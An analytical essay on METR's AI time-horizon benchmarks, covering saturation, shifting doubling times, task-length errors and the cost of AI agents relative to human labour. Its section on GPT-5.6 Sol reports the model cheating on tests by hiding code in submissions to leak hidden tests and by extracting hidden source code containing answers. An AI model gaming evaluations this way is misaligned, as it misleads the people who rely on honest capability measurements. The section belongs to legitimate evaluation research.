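Saturation usually makes benchmark scores bunch together just below the maximum. Lee's example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which leading models have all scored between 88 and 93% since 2024. A time horizon has no maximum, so saturation makes the estimate unstable instead. If a model passed every attempt at every task, raising *h* would always improve the fit, and the best estimate would be infinite. A finite estimate requires some failures, and if only a few tasks produce them, the estimate depends mainly on those tasks.

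METR reached this point when it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. This interval lies inside the one for Opus 4.6. METR added the result to its public chart in May, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

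The limit is at 16 hours because only five of the 228 tasks are that long or longer. Suppose a model passes two of the five and then, after a small improvement, passes three. The odds of success rise by a factor of 2.25, from 2/3 to 3/2. If the horizon depended on these tasks alone and the slope stayed at 0.6, the horizon would rise by a factor of 2.25^(1/0.6), or nearly four. The full fit also uses the other 223 tasks, so the real change would be smaller. But if the model already passes nearly all of those tasks, they provide little information about the task length at which its success rate drops below 50%.

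METR believes the suite could still show that a much more capable model was ahead of the public models of the time, but The Decoder reports that the suite can't support precise comparisons or extrapolations in this range. A figure of 16 hours or more for Mythos Preview therefore means that the model passed a good share of the hardest tasks available. A later estimate of 32 hours on the same suite would be weak evidence that the horizon had doubled.

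### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on TH1.1 in June 2026, the difficulty was deciding which attempts counted as passes. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent program. It defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, to get a better score. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

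METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although both are based on the same attempts by the same model. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, but the longest task in the suite takes about 30 hours.

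None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task without cheating. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving these attempts out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. It would also make the model's record look better than it was if the model was more likely to cheat when it was struggling.

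METR concluded that none of the figures was a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The wording of the instructions may also affect how often a model cheats, so even the 11.3-hour figure may depend partly on how METR phrased its tasks. METR instead used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to infer that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models on software and research tasks. That may well be correct, but because the assessment relies on the trend, it isn't independent evidence that the trend has continued.

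## How the choice of tasks and models changes the doubling time

A doubling time rests on many models released over several years, so it can be fairly steady even when no single horizon is. The change of suite in January 2026 put this to the test, because METR fitted the trend to both the old horizons and the new ones:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
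| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The exact match since 2019 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both fits use the same TH1 figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR didn't retest on the new suite. These are the oldest models, so they strongly affect the slope. The horizons that fell most were those of two GPT-4 versions from 2023. In the fit since 2019, these versions are fairly close to the average release date, so lowering their horizons moves the line down without changing its slope much. In a fit that begins in 2023, they are the earliest models, so the same change makes the line steeper.

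METR points out that 131 days lies within the TH1 interval for the same period. But that interval shows how much the result might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and TH1.1 kept 102 of the 170 original tasks unchanged, which make up 45% of the new suite. Results from two suites with that much overlap should agree more closely than results from two independent ones. METR's explanation for the difference is that the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. If so, 131 days is the doubling time for a somewhat different quantity, and neither figure is a correction of the other.

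The models differ as well. METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 horizons, and for only 11 of the 17 that had been the best of their time. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed a different scaffold, and some had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend.

### Moving the endpoints

A line through just two models shows where the change since 2023 comes from. The doubling time is then

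(days between the two releases) / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon)

OpenAI released the first version of GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, 986 days later. On TH1, their horizons are 5.4 and 289 minutes, which is 5.74 doublings and a doubling time of 172 days. On TH1.1, their horizons are 3.5 and 320 minutes, which is 6.51 doublings and a doubling time of 151 days.

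Opus 4.5's horizon rose by 31 minutes and GPT-4's fell by less than two, but the doubling time depends only on the ratios between horizons. The fall in GPT-4's horizon adds log₂(5.4/3.5), or 0.63 of a doubling, while the rise in Opus 4.5's adds 0.15. About four-fifths of the apparent speed-up therefore comes from remeasuring GPT-4, which was nearly three years old.

Even that share depends on the endpoint. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, so in a comparison that ends with GPT-5, the old and new models each account for about half of the change. Starting with GPT-4o, from May 2024, makes a much bigger difference:

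| First and last model | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 188 days | 148 days |
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 172 days | 151 days |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 115 days | 83 days |
| GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 | 113 days | 93 days |

GPT-4o came out 426 days after GPT-4, but its horizon on TH1.1 is only about 5 minutes, half a doubling longer than GPT-4's. Over the next 560 days, up to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled six times. The last row of the table is close to METR's fits since 2024, which gave doubling times of 109 and 89 days. The faster trend since 2024 therefore comes in large part from leaving out the slow period between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

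There are arguments for and against leaving out the earlier models. Reasoning models arrived at the end of 2024, which is a reason, independent of the chart, to think that the rate of progress changed around then. But a trend line that starts just after a slow period includes the catch-up and leaves out the delay. If progress comes in bursts, any analyst who starts the line at the beginning of a burst will find a short doubling time.

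Part of GPT-4o's low horizon may come from a change in the software that runs the tests. When METR changed the task suite, it also switched from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. When METR ran the old tasks on both, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes on Vivaria and 6.0 minutes on Inspect, while Opus 4.5's was 289 minutes on Vivaria and 270 minutes on Inspect. The doubling time between the two models therefore falls from 113 to 102 days. This 11-day drop is about half of the total change for this pair.

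METR concluded that the software explains a relatively small share of the changes overall. With the new tasks, the two systems gave nearly the same results for the three models it compared. GPT-4o's estimate was 6 minutes on one system and 5 on the other, and because these estimates are so short, the one-minute difference is about a quarter of a doubling.

### From a start date to a forecast

Forecasts based on different doubling times diverge quickly. Suppose a forecaster extrapolates from Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon to the best horizon at the end of 2026, about 400 days later. A doubling time of 196 days gives 22 hours, 131 days gives 45 hours, and 89 days gives about 120 hours. All three doubling times come from METR's table for TH1.1.

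In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes facing this choice in January 2026. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and the researcher forecast 24 hours to allow for faster recent growth. A month later, the forecast already seemed much too low to the researcher.

The gap looks larger still when expressed as annual growth. METR's doubling time of 131 days would mean roughly sevenfold growth a year and its 89 days about seventeenfold, compared with less than fourfold for the long-run trend. The title of *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a commentary on TH1.1, implies a doubling time of about 110 days. The commentary forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' compute spending and could no longer expand so fast.

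A forecast can also depend on one recent model. In February 2026, a forecaster tried to estimate the time horizons of GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 from their scores on other coding benchmarks, without waiting for METR's slower tests. On 20 February, the forecaster added newly available data for Gemini 3.1, and the results changed substantially. METR published its own estimates for GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 the same day.

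### What the shortest tasks hold in place

The oldest models can do only very short tasks, and removing those tasks nearly eliminates the trend. In May 2025, abstractapplic (2025) reproduced the original analysis and tested variations of it in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. (HCAST is the collection that supplies most of METR's longer tasks, and abstractapplic had written one of them.) One variation used only the HCAST tasks that METR had classed as fully private, so that no developer could have trained on them. This moved the projected date at which AI would manage month-long tasks from before 2030 to mid-2039.

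Megan Kinniment, who co-wrote the paper, replied that METR would have to rethink both the suite and the analysis if the results really depended so much on whether tasks were private. But Kinniment suspected that the change arose because abstractapplic's filter had removed all of the tasks shorter than a minute. Those tasks come from a separate set that METR wrote for the paper, and they are private too. Without them, the models from before 2023 fail every task and have no measurable horizon, so the trend covers about two years instead of six.

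abstractapplic put the short tasks and the old models back, and also corrected the target from a month of clock time to a month of working hours. The date became mid-2030, only about half a year later than with all the tasks. A fit to models since GPT-4o gave mid-2029. So most of the alarming result came from the loss of the short tasks, and little of it from privacy.

Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, calculated how much the filter reduced precision. Only 32 of the 170 tasks were fully private HCAST tasks, which makes the error bars about √(170/32), or 2.3, times as wide. Cutting the range of release dates to a third makes the error in the slope about three times as large, for a combined factor of 6.9. When Kwa ran the fit without the short tasks and without RE-Bench, METR's program at first stopped with errors because longer tasks did not turn out to be harder in some of the resampled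 suites. With those errors suppressed and the trend taken from 2024–2025, the 80% interval for when models would reach month-long tasks ran from early 2026 to mid-2047.

The interval contains METR's main estimate, and Kwa called it consistent but pretty uninformative, which seems right. METR had run into the same problem while developing the method. An early chart used only HCAST tasks and models released within six months of each other, and extending its trend by one year gave time horizons anywhere from 30 minutes to two years. METR wrote the short tasks to fix this.

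The remedy makes the long-run trend depend on tasks that have little in common with software projects. Kwa conceded that the short set has flaws, including that Claude wrote many of the questions, but thought it unlikely that GPT-2's or GPT-3's horizon would differ tenfold on another set. If GPT-2's horizon were ten times too high or too low, the doubling time from GPT-2 to o3 would be about 150 or 270 days, respectively, instead of 190. GPT-2's two-second horizon is an odd basis for a forecast about month-long projects, but without a model that old there would be hardly any long-run trend to extend.

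### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

The original paper made a strong case that the trend could hold even if the horizons were badly wrong. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the date at which AI reached a given task length would move by only about two years. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 1.9 years at 207 days each. They also varied the analysis in several ways, and Kinniment could not recall any change that moved the date by nearly as much as abstractapplic's first result. When they left out only the shortest tasks, they found that the trend for 2023 to 2025 agreed with the one since 2019.

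Results from other tasks support the same conclusion. On WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, estimated horizons in early 2026 were almost four times as long as METR's, but they doubled at a fairly similar rate, about every five months. A fourfold difference is two doublings, so the two trends are about ten months apart.

All of this holds for an error that multiplies every length by the same factor. An error that grows with task length behaves differently. Suppose the measured length *t′* is related to the true length *t* by

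t′ = c · t^k

where *c* and *k* are constants. A model's measured horizon *h′* is then related to its true horizon *h* in the same way, and taking logarithms gives

log h′ = log c + k · log h

The constant *c* only shifts the line, but the exponent *k* multiplies its slope, so the true doubling time is *k* times the measured one. If METR's lengths were right for one-minute tasks but twice the true length for 16-hour tasks, with the error growing smoothly in between, *k* would be 1.10. A measured doubling time of 131 days would then mean a true doubling time of 144 days. If the lengths were four times the true length at 16 hours, the true doubling time would be 157 days.

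These changes are modest for such large errors because the errors build up over nearly ten doublings of task length. The doubling time changes more when the error starts abruptly and affects only the newest models. If errors in the lengths of the longest tasks had doubled the measured horizon of Opus 4.5 but left those of GPT-4 and GPT-4o correct, fixing them would raise the doubling time on TH1.1 from 151 to 179 days when measured from GPT-4, and from 93 to 112 days when measured from GPT-4o. The same error has a proportionally larger effect over a shorter period because the period contains fewer doublings.

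The fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 was an error of this kind. The correction lowered estimates by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. If it had lowered the estimate for Opus 4.5 by the full 20% and left GPT-4's unchanged, the doubling time between the two models would have risen from 151 to 159 days.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software, provides a clearer example. When Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on it, the horizons again grew exponentially, but with a shorter doubling time. They attributed the difference to the tasks' time labels, which they thought understated the time needed for easier tasks by more than for harder ones. Such labels stretch the scale and make *k* greater than 1.

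abstractapplic suspected that METR's suite has the same fault. The tasks that METR timed with people tend to be the easier ones, and timing may make them look slightly easier still, because METR averages only the successful attempts and mostly stopped people at eight hours. The tasks with estimated lengths tend to be harder, and estimates may exaggerate them. For abstractapplic's own task, METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version and 10 hours for the hard one. The main evidence for those figures came from a tester whom abstractapplic had recruited, and both of them earned more if the reported time was longer.

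Yet when abstractapplic left out every task with an estimated length, the forecast hardly changed. One likely reason is that models in early 2025 failed nearly all of those tasks, so it made little difference whether one was labelled as 10 hours or 18. abstractapplic warned that this wouldn't last, and it hasn't, because most of the lengths above eight hours are now estimates and the best models pass many of those tasks.

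The most direct test so far of errors in the human times is a reanalysis from November 2026, in which ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in those times through both stages of the calculation, including the tasks that no person completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, and the effect of counting people's failed attempts shows why. Counting them raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and the gap between the smallest and largest increases is only a fifth of a doubling. Even if the oldest model had the smallest increase and the newest had the largest, the slope of the trend would barely change.

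ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger programmers worked on the harder tasks. If they did, *k* would be less than 1, and horizons would be doubling faster than METR reports. This bias would act in the opposite direction to the one abstractapplic described, and nobody has yet shown which is larger.

### Telling a break from noise

A steady doubling time assumes a straight line. The harder problem is to decide whether the line has bent. For *n* models spread evenly over *T* years, the standard error of the slope is roughly

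(s / T) · √(12 / n)

where *s* is the typical distance of a model from the line, measured in doublings. The true slope usually lies within two standard errors of the fitted one. Suppose that models typically miss the line by a factor of 1.5, or about 0.6 of a doubling, and that six leading models appear each year:

| Time since the suspected break | Models | Slope uncertain by (two standard errors) |
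|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 | 4.8 doublings a year |
| 1 year | 6 | 1.7 doublings a year |
| 2 years | 12 | 0.6 doublings a year |

A doubling time of 196 days is 1.9 doublings a year, 131 days is 2.8, and 89 days is 4.1. A change from 196 days to 89 would be detectable after about a year, while a change from 196 to 131 would take one to two years to detect. Six months of data could hardly show any change. With only three models, even the figure in the table is too optimistic, because three points also give a poor estimate of the scatter.

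The calculation assumes that the date of the break was known in advance. An analyst who tries several start dates and reports the one with the steepest slope will often find an acceleration in pure noise. METR's record on this is fairly good. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, the original report from March 2025 noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, though only six data points supported this. Models released after that note can be used to test this without choosing a start date. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, to Opus 4.5 nine months later, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes on TH1.1. That is a doubling time of 113 days, or 3.7 months, and TH1 gives almost the same result. This is within the range METR had suggested, but two models with wide confidence intervals aren't enough to settle whether progress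 sped up.

That supports a faster rate since 2024 but doesn't show the shape of the curve. For models up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than linear growth in hours or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. With more data, the alternatives are harder to tell apart. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* finds that four plausible trend shapes fit TH1.1 about equally well but give very different forecasts.

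A sharp dispute about acceleration in late 2026 concerned a different measure, Anthropic's internal index combining many benchmark scores. METR estimated from the company's data that its models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. The result depended partly on which models were in the fit. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledged that the public models alone were compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the slope. He argued that adding the unreleased models ruled this out. Adding them also raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 times to 1.9.

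dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart for public models only, for the Opus models only, and for the largest model family at each date. dprkay agreed that a jump alone doesn't fit, but found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well. The distinction matters for forecasts, because a jump happens once and a steeper slope continues.

dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models share their dates with public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points differently, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. If these are versions of the same underlying model, as dprkay infers, they add points to the chart but little independent evidence about the trend. They are much like several versions of one task in METR's suite.

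The trend for one company's models also differs from the trend for the best models from any developer. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with its competitors. A company that starts behind and ends ahead improves faster than the frontier does over the same period. METR's time-horizon chart avoids this problem by using the leading models from every developer, although it can include only the models that METR has had the time and access to test.

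### Different work, different slope

Naam's larger argument is about the choice of tasks. OpenAI and Google have published how often their models succeed at work their own staff give them. From these figures, Naam estimates that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The time horizons predicted from benchmark scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

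A constant 33-fold gap would delay the forecasts by five doublings, or a little under two years at 131 days each, without changing the doubling time. But Naam claims that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If so, the doubling time is longer for real research work than for METR's tasks, and correcting the task lengths would not make the two doubling times equal.

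The data cover only five months at one company, and by the calculation above, the estimated rate could easily be far from the true one. They also have a selection effect that METR's fixed suite doesn't have. Researchers choose which tasks to give their models, and they may choose harder tasks of the same length as the models improve. Success rates would then rise slowly even if the models were improving quickly. Still, the tasks in Naam's comparison are ones that people actually wanted done, unlike most benchmark problems.

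METR's latest suite, TH2, addresses both the shortage of long tasks and the gap between benchmarks and research. Kinniment and colleagues report a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Whether that counts as an acceleration depends on which earlier figure it is compared with. Compared with METR's best-known figure, seven months for models since 2019, the pace has nearly doubled. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot, close to the TH1.1 figure since 2023, and compared with that the new result looks like a slight change. Compared with the TH1.1 figure of 89 days since 2024, it looks like a slowdown. A fair comparison would need the same models over the same period on both suites.

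Newsroom America reports that tasks with automatic scoring still show exponential growth, but the models did worse on work that calls for judgement. They failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, so models may well improve at different rates on the two kinds of work. The 110-day doubling time can't simply be applied to choosing a research direction, however many long coding tasks METR adds.

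## Larger tasks and heavier spending are different causes of rising cost

A model's bill for a task can rise because the task is bigger, or because the model spends more on a task of the same size. Rearranging the definition of the cost ratio separates the two causes:

cost = task length in human hours × hourly wage × cost ratio

Suppose a person earns $150 an hour, and a model completes a one-hour task at a cost ratio of 3%. The model costs 1 × $150 × 0.03, or $4.50. If a later model completes an eight-hour task at the same ratio, it costs $36. The cost per task has risen eightfold, but so has the cost of paying a person to do it, from $150 to $1,200, so the model still costs 3% as much as the person. If the later model had instead cost $36 on the one-hour task, the cost ratio would have risen to 24%.

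Cost increases from larger tasks can continue for as long as models keep improving. At 3% of the human cost, a 64-hour task would cost $288, compared with $9,600 for a person. Another eightfold increase from heavier spending would raise the ratio of model cost to human cost from 24% to 192%, making it cheaper to hire a person. Starting from 3%, the ratio can double only about five times before it reaches 100%.

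If wages stay the same, the number of times cost doubles in a year equals the number of times task length doubles plus the number of times the cost ratio doubles. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, task length doubles 2.8 times a year. If the cost of a task at the horizon doubled every 100 days, the ratio would double 0.9 times a year and take almost six years to rise from 3% to 100%. If that cost doubled every 60 days, the same rise would take a year and a half.

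### Greenblatt's argument

In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) used this distinction to argue that most recent progress probably doesn't depend on unsustainable spending. The post appeared in February on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A developer can spread the cost of training over every later use of the model, but someone has to pay for inference each time. If performance improves only because inference spending rises as a share of what a person would cost for the same task, the improvement can't be repeated many times.

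The argument is about a curve that plots the longest task AI can complete half the time against the budget per task. For people, this curve is a straight line because Greenblatt defines a task's length as the time in which a randomly chosen member of a reference group has a 50% chance of completing it. Paying for twice as many hours therefore buys a task twice as long.

Greenblatt expects the curve for AI to start similarly, with twice the budget allowing tasks roughly twice as long, because larger tasks take more work. A model can't write a software project in fewer tokens than a concise version of the code contains. It could in principle answer a long maths problem with a single number, but Greenblatt expects cost to rise roughly in line with length there too. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, similarly argues that harder tasks often need more steps, and that more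 reinforcement learning doesn't seem to let models do many more steps in the computation for each token.

After this near-linear stretch, the curve flattens. Greenblatt suggests that where results are easy to check, there may be a wide range in which doubling the task length takes eight times the compute. The human price only doubles, so each doubling in length multiplies the ratio of AI cost to human cost by four. METR (2026) offers one explanation in its July note on the public model-training contest. If an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, it may beat a person on a budget of $1,000, but running it again won't double the gain, because it has already found most of the improvements it can.

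Greenblatt's remaining premise is that a more capable model will be a little cheaper along the whole curve and stay near-linear up to longer tasks. Longer tasks in this near-linear range cost more in dollars but not as a share of the human price. Greenblatt counts a gain as inference scaling only when it comes from a higher ratio of AI cost to human cost, so completing these tasks doesn't qualify.

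The following invented example compares an old model with two possible successors and assumes human work costs $150 an hour. Successor A's curve stays linear for longer than the old model's, while Successor B's starts to flatten at the same point as the old model's but less sharply.

| Task length | Old model | Successor A | Successor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $4.50 (3%) | $4.50 (3%) | $4.50 (3%) |
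| 2 hours | $36 (12%) | $9 (3%) | $18 (6%) |
| 4 hours | $288 (48%) | $18 (3%) | $72 (12%) |
| 8 hours | $2,304 (192%) | $144 (12%) | $288 (24%) |

A customer who pays 3% of the human price can go from one-hour to four-hour tasks with successor A, but gains nothing from successor B. At 12%, A raises the longest task the customer can complete from two hours to eight, and B raises it from two to four. B improves on the old model only for customers willing to pay more than 3%. Whether a new model looks like progress at a constant cost ratio can therefore depend on which ratio the analyst chooses.

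Greenblatt's curves are also drawn from invented data, which the post labels as fake. Greenblatt says only that he suspects models in 2025 mostly improved in the way successor A does. He allows for exceptions, such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where some of the key advances were probably ways of using much more compute relative to human cost. He explains what to measure but doesn't provide the measurements. The post was partly a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates of hourly cost suggest the opposite.

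The range of task lengths over which cost grows almost linearly may also be shorter outside benchmarks. For example, an engineer might spend most of a four-hour job working out what the customer needs. A model without that context may try many wrong approaches, so its costs could grow faster than the task length.

### Human cost as the yardstick

Greenblatt concedes that human cost isn't deeply fundamental, but argues that it reflects economic usefulness and probably tracks some natural measure of a task's size. Human cost is clearly the relevant comparison for a buyer choosing between a person and an AI system, though the result depends on which person the buyer would otherwise hire.

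One of the faults that Kwa and colleagues tested in METR's own code took a maintainer 5 minutes to fix and an outside contractor 81 minutes. At $150 an hour, the maintainer's fix would cost $12.50 and the contractor's about $200. If an agent fixed the fault for $6, its cost ratio would be 48% compared with the maintainer and 3% compared with the contractor.

Someone also has to check the agent's work. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to score each attempt. This adds $8.75, which makes the agent more expensive than the maintainer unless the maintainer's own fix would need the same review. A few minutes of checking would be a small share of the cost of a long task, though checking a week's work presumably takes longer.

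The same tests give some reason to doubt that human time measures a task's natural size. A maintainer took five minutes to add simple comments to ten files, but the models failed this task in all 30 attempts. The contractor's time of about an hour and a half was a better guide to the task's difficulty for the models.

As with doubling times, an error that grows with task length distorts the trend more than one that is the same for every task. The length an analyst assigns to a task doesn't change the cost of running the model, so overstating the length fourfold makes the cost ratio four times too low. If METR's estimates for its longest tasks are too high, the measured ratio could stay flat while the true ratio rises.

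Tokens can also be a small part of the cost of running an agent. In the model-training contest, METR gave its agents continuous access to four servers with high-end AI chips, and experiments on them made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. A ratio based on tokens alone would be three to ten times too low. METR thinks its set-up was inefficient and that a better one would run fewer experiments. People need to run experiments too, so a fair comparison has to include that cost for both agents and people. METR's figure of $2,500 for each 1% improvement covers only human labour.

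### METR's figures for the cost of a run

In the original time-horizon paper, Kwa and colleagues briefly compared model costs with human pay. They assumed a wage of $143.61 an hour, the average pay of a Google L4 engineer over a 2,000-hour year. In more than 80% of successful runs, the model cost less than a tenth as much as the human, or under about $14 per hour of human work. That $14 would be nearly 30% of $50, METR's minimum hourly rate for its own contractors.

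Kwa and colleagues concluded that spending on inference could rise substantially and still be lower than the cost of human labor. Every model did better with a larger token budget, but most stopped improving far below the maximum budget, so letting those agents run longer would have achieved little. The study had no cost data for o3 and o4-mini, its most recent reasoning models, which makes the cost comparison much less useful for judging whether reasoning models have become more expensive relative to people.

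The 80% figure also counts every successful run equally, whether the task takes one minute or eight hours. Long successes were rare, so all of them could be in the remaining 20%. The figure therefore shows that most successes were cheap, but not how the cost ratio changes as tasks get longer.

In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, host Daniel Filan asked Rein, a co-author of the paper, whether progress was due to more expensive runs. Filan imagined a one-minute task costing $1, a two-minute task $2 and a four-minute task $4. In that case, models might eventually be able to do a month's work, but hiring a person for the month might be cheaper.

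In Filan's example, though, the model costs $60 for each hour a person would need, however long the task. That is 42% of the hourly wage METR assumes. A person would be cheaper than the model only at a wage below $60 an hour, whether the task took a month or a minute. For AI to lose its cost advantage on longer tasks, its costs have to grow faster than task length.

Rein replied that METR's agents had a limit of around 8 million tokens, which made them at least ten times cheaper than a suitably skilled person on the longer tasks. Rein didn't know the exact costs, partly because discounts for repeated text complicate the calculation. METR wasn't very worried about cost at the time, but Rein expected very long tasks to become expensive as models got better at using inference compute.

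The token limit may help to explain the low cost. At the illustrative prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, 8 million tokens cost about $34 if the model writes a tenth of them. That is 23% of METR's assumed human price for a one-hour task, but only 3% for an eight-hour one. With a fixed limit, the highest possible ratio of model cost to human cost falls as tasks get longer. An eight-hour task that needed $200 of tokens would appear in the data as a failure costing $34 rather than as an expensive success.

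### Why successful runs look cheap

Even without a token limit, counting only successful runs makes AI look cheaper than it is. Tasks that take humans the same amount of time can take a model different amounts of work, and the model is more likely to succeed on those that take less. The calculation then leaves out the tasks it fails, along with the cost of attempting them.

Suppose a firm gives a model ten eight-hour tasks, each of which a person would do for $1,200. The model completes three at $30 each and fails seven at $100 each. Each success costs 2.5% of the human price. But the firm has spent $790 to get three tasks done, or $263 each, which is 22% of the human price. If it then hires people for the other seven, all ten tasks cost $9,190, compared with $12,000 without AI. The firm saves 23%, whereas counting only the successful runs would give a saving of 97.5%.

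If repeated attempts at a task were independent, the expected cost of getting one success would be

cost of a success + (1 − p) / p × cost of a failure

where *p* is the success rate. At the 50% time horizon, (1 − *p*)/*p* is 1, so if failures cost as much as successes, the true cost per success is twice the success-only figure. At a success rate of 20%, it is five times as high. Retrying works less well than the formula implies, because models tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly.

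This bias affects trends less than levels if models are compared at the same success rate. If every model succeeds half the time and spends as much on failures as on successes, every ratio is too low by a factor of two, but the trend is correct. If newer models persist longer before they fail, however, their costs rise in a way that isn't reflected in the cost of successful runs. Comparing task lengths for a single model is riskier because the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The successes then become less typical of tasks of that length, and their cost ratio may fall even if the ratio for a typical long task is rising.

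There is still reason to look at successes separately. The cost of a failure doesn't show how much a success would have cost, and a firm that knows successes are usually cheap can limit its losses by stopping each run early. The firm needs a reliable way to recognise failures. An automatic scorer does this in METR's suite, but many firms would have to pay for such checking.

Human costs have a similar bias, because METR's task lengths come only from people who succeeded, and often fewer than half succeeded on longer tasks. If a firm also had to pay for failed human attempts, the human price would rise and the cost ratio would fall. The size of this effect is hard to estimate, because METR's payment scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Although METR paid for up to eight hours per task, Kwa and colleagues calculated a time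 horizon of about 1.5 hours for these people using the same method as for models, and they considered this artificially low.

### OpenAI's spending on agents

Records of total spending include the failures, but they don't reveal the cost ratio either. OpenAI's median of $2,400 per researcher per day in October 2026 was up 62% from September, when it was $1,500 according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. At $150 an hour, the increase could have come about in very different ways:

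| | Human hours of work completed per day | Cost ratio | Daily spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 50 | 20% | $1,500 |
| October, more work | 80 | 20% | $2,400 |
| October, heavier spending | 50 | 32% | $2,400 |
| October, more work at a better price | 100 | 16% | $2,400 |

The hours and ratios are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real figures. The October median gives only a break-even point. At $150 an hour, $2,400 pays for 16 hours of human work, so the agents are cheaper than people if they complete more than 16 hours' worth of that work each day for the median researcher.

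The amount of work has certainly grown. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, agent running time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, where an agent-workday is eight hours of continuous running. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. But these are hours of machine time, and an agent may take one hour to finish a task that would take a person eight, or run for eight hours and produce nothing useful.

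Dividing spending by running time doesn't reliably separate the two causes. For mid-August, OpenAI reported median spending of just over $600 a day and 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, or roughly $200 per agent-workday. The later figures give about $420, which suggests that an hour of running time now costs twice as much. However, the spending figures are medians, while the running times are averages over the whole research organisation, so a few very heavy users raise the running times much more than the spending figures.

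Tasks also seem to have become larger. According to OpenAI's September report, researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level work. In a separate study of how people use its agents, OpenAI found that the share of users who had made at least one request that would take a person more than an hour rose to 70.2% between December 2025 and May 2026. Even this evidence is indirect, since users who make more requests are more likely to make at least one long one, whether or not their typical request has grown.

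Meanwhile, the agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. If the cost per attempt had stayed the same, the cost per completed task would have halved. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, which would have cut the cost per completed task by almost two-thirds. So the cost ratio may have fallen even as spending rose sharply, although OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may have affected the success rates. Human help also adds to the cost, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the six months before the September report needed at least one intervention.

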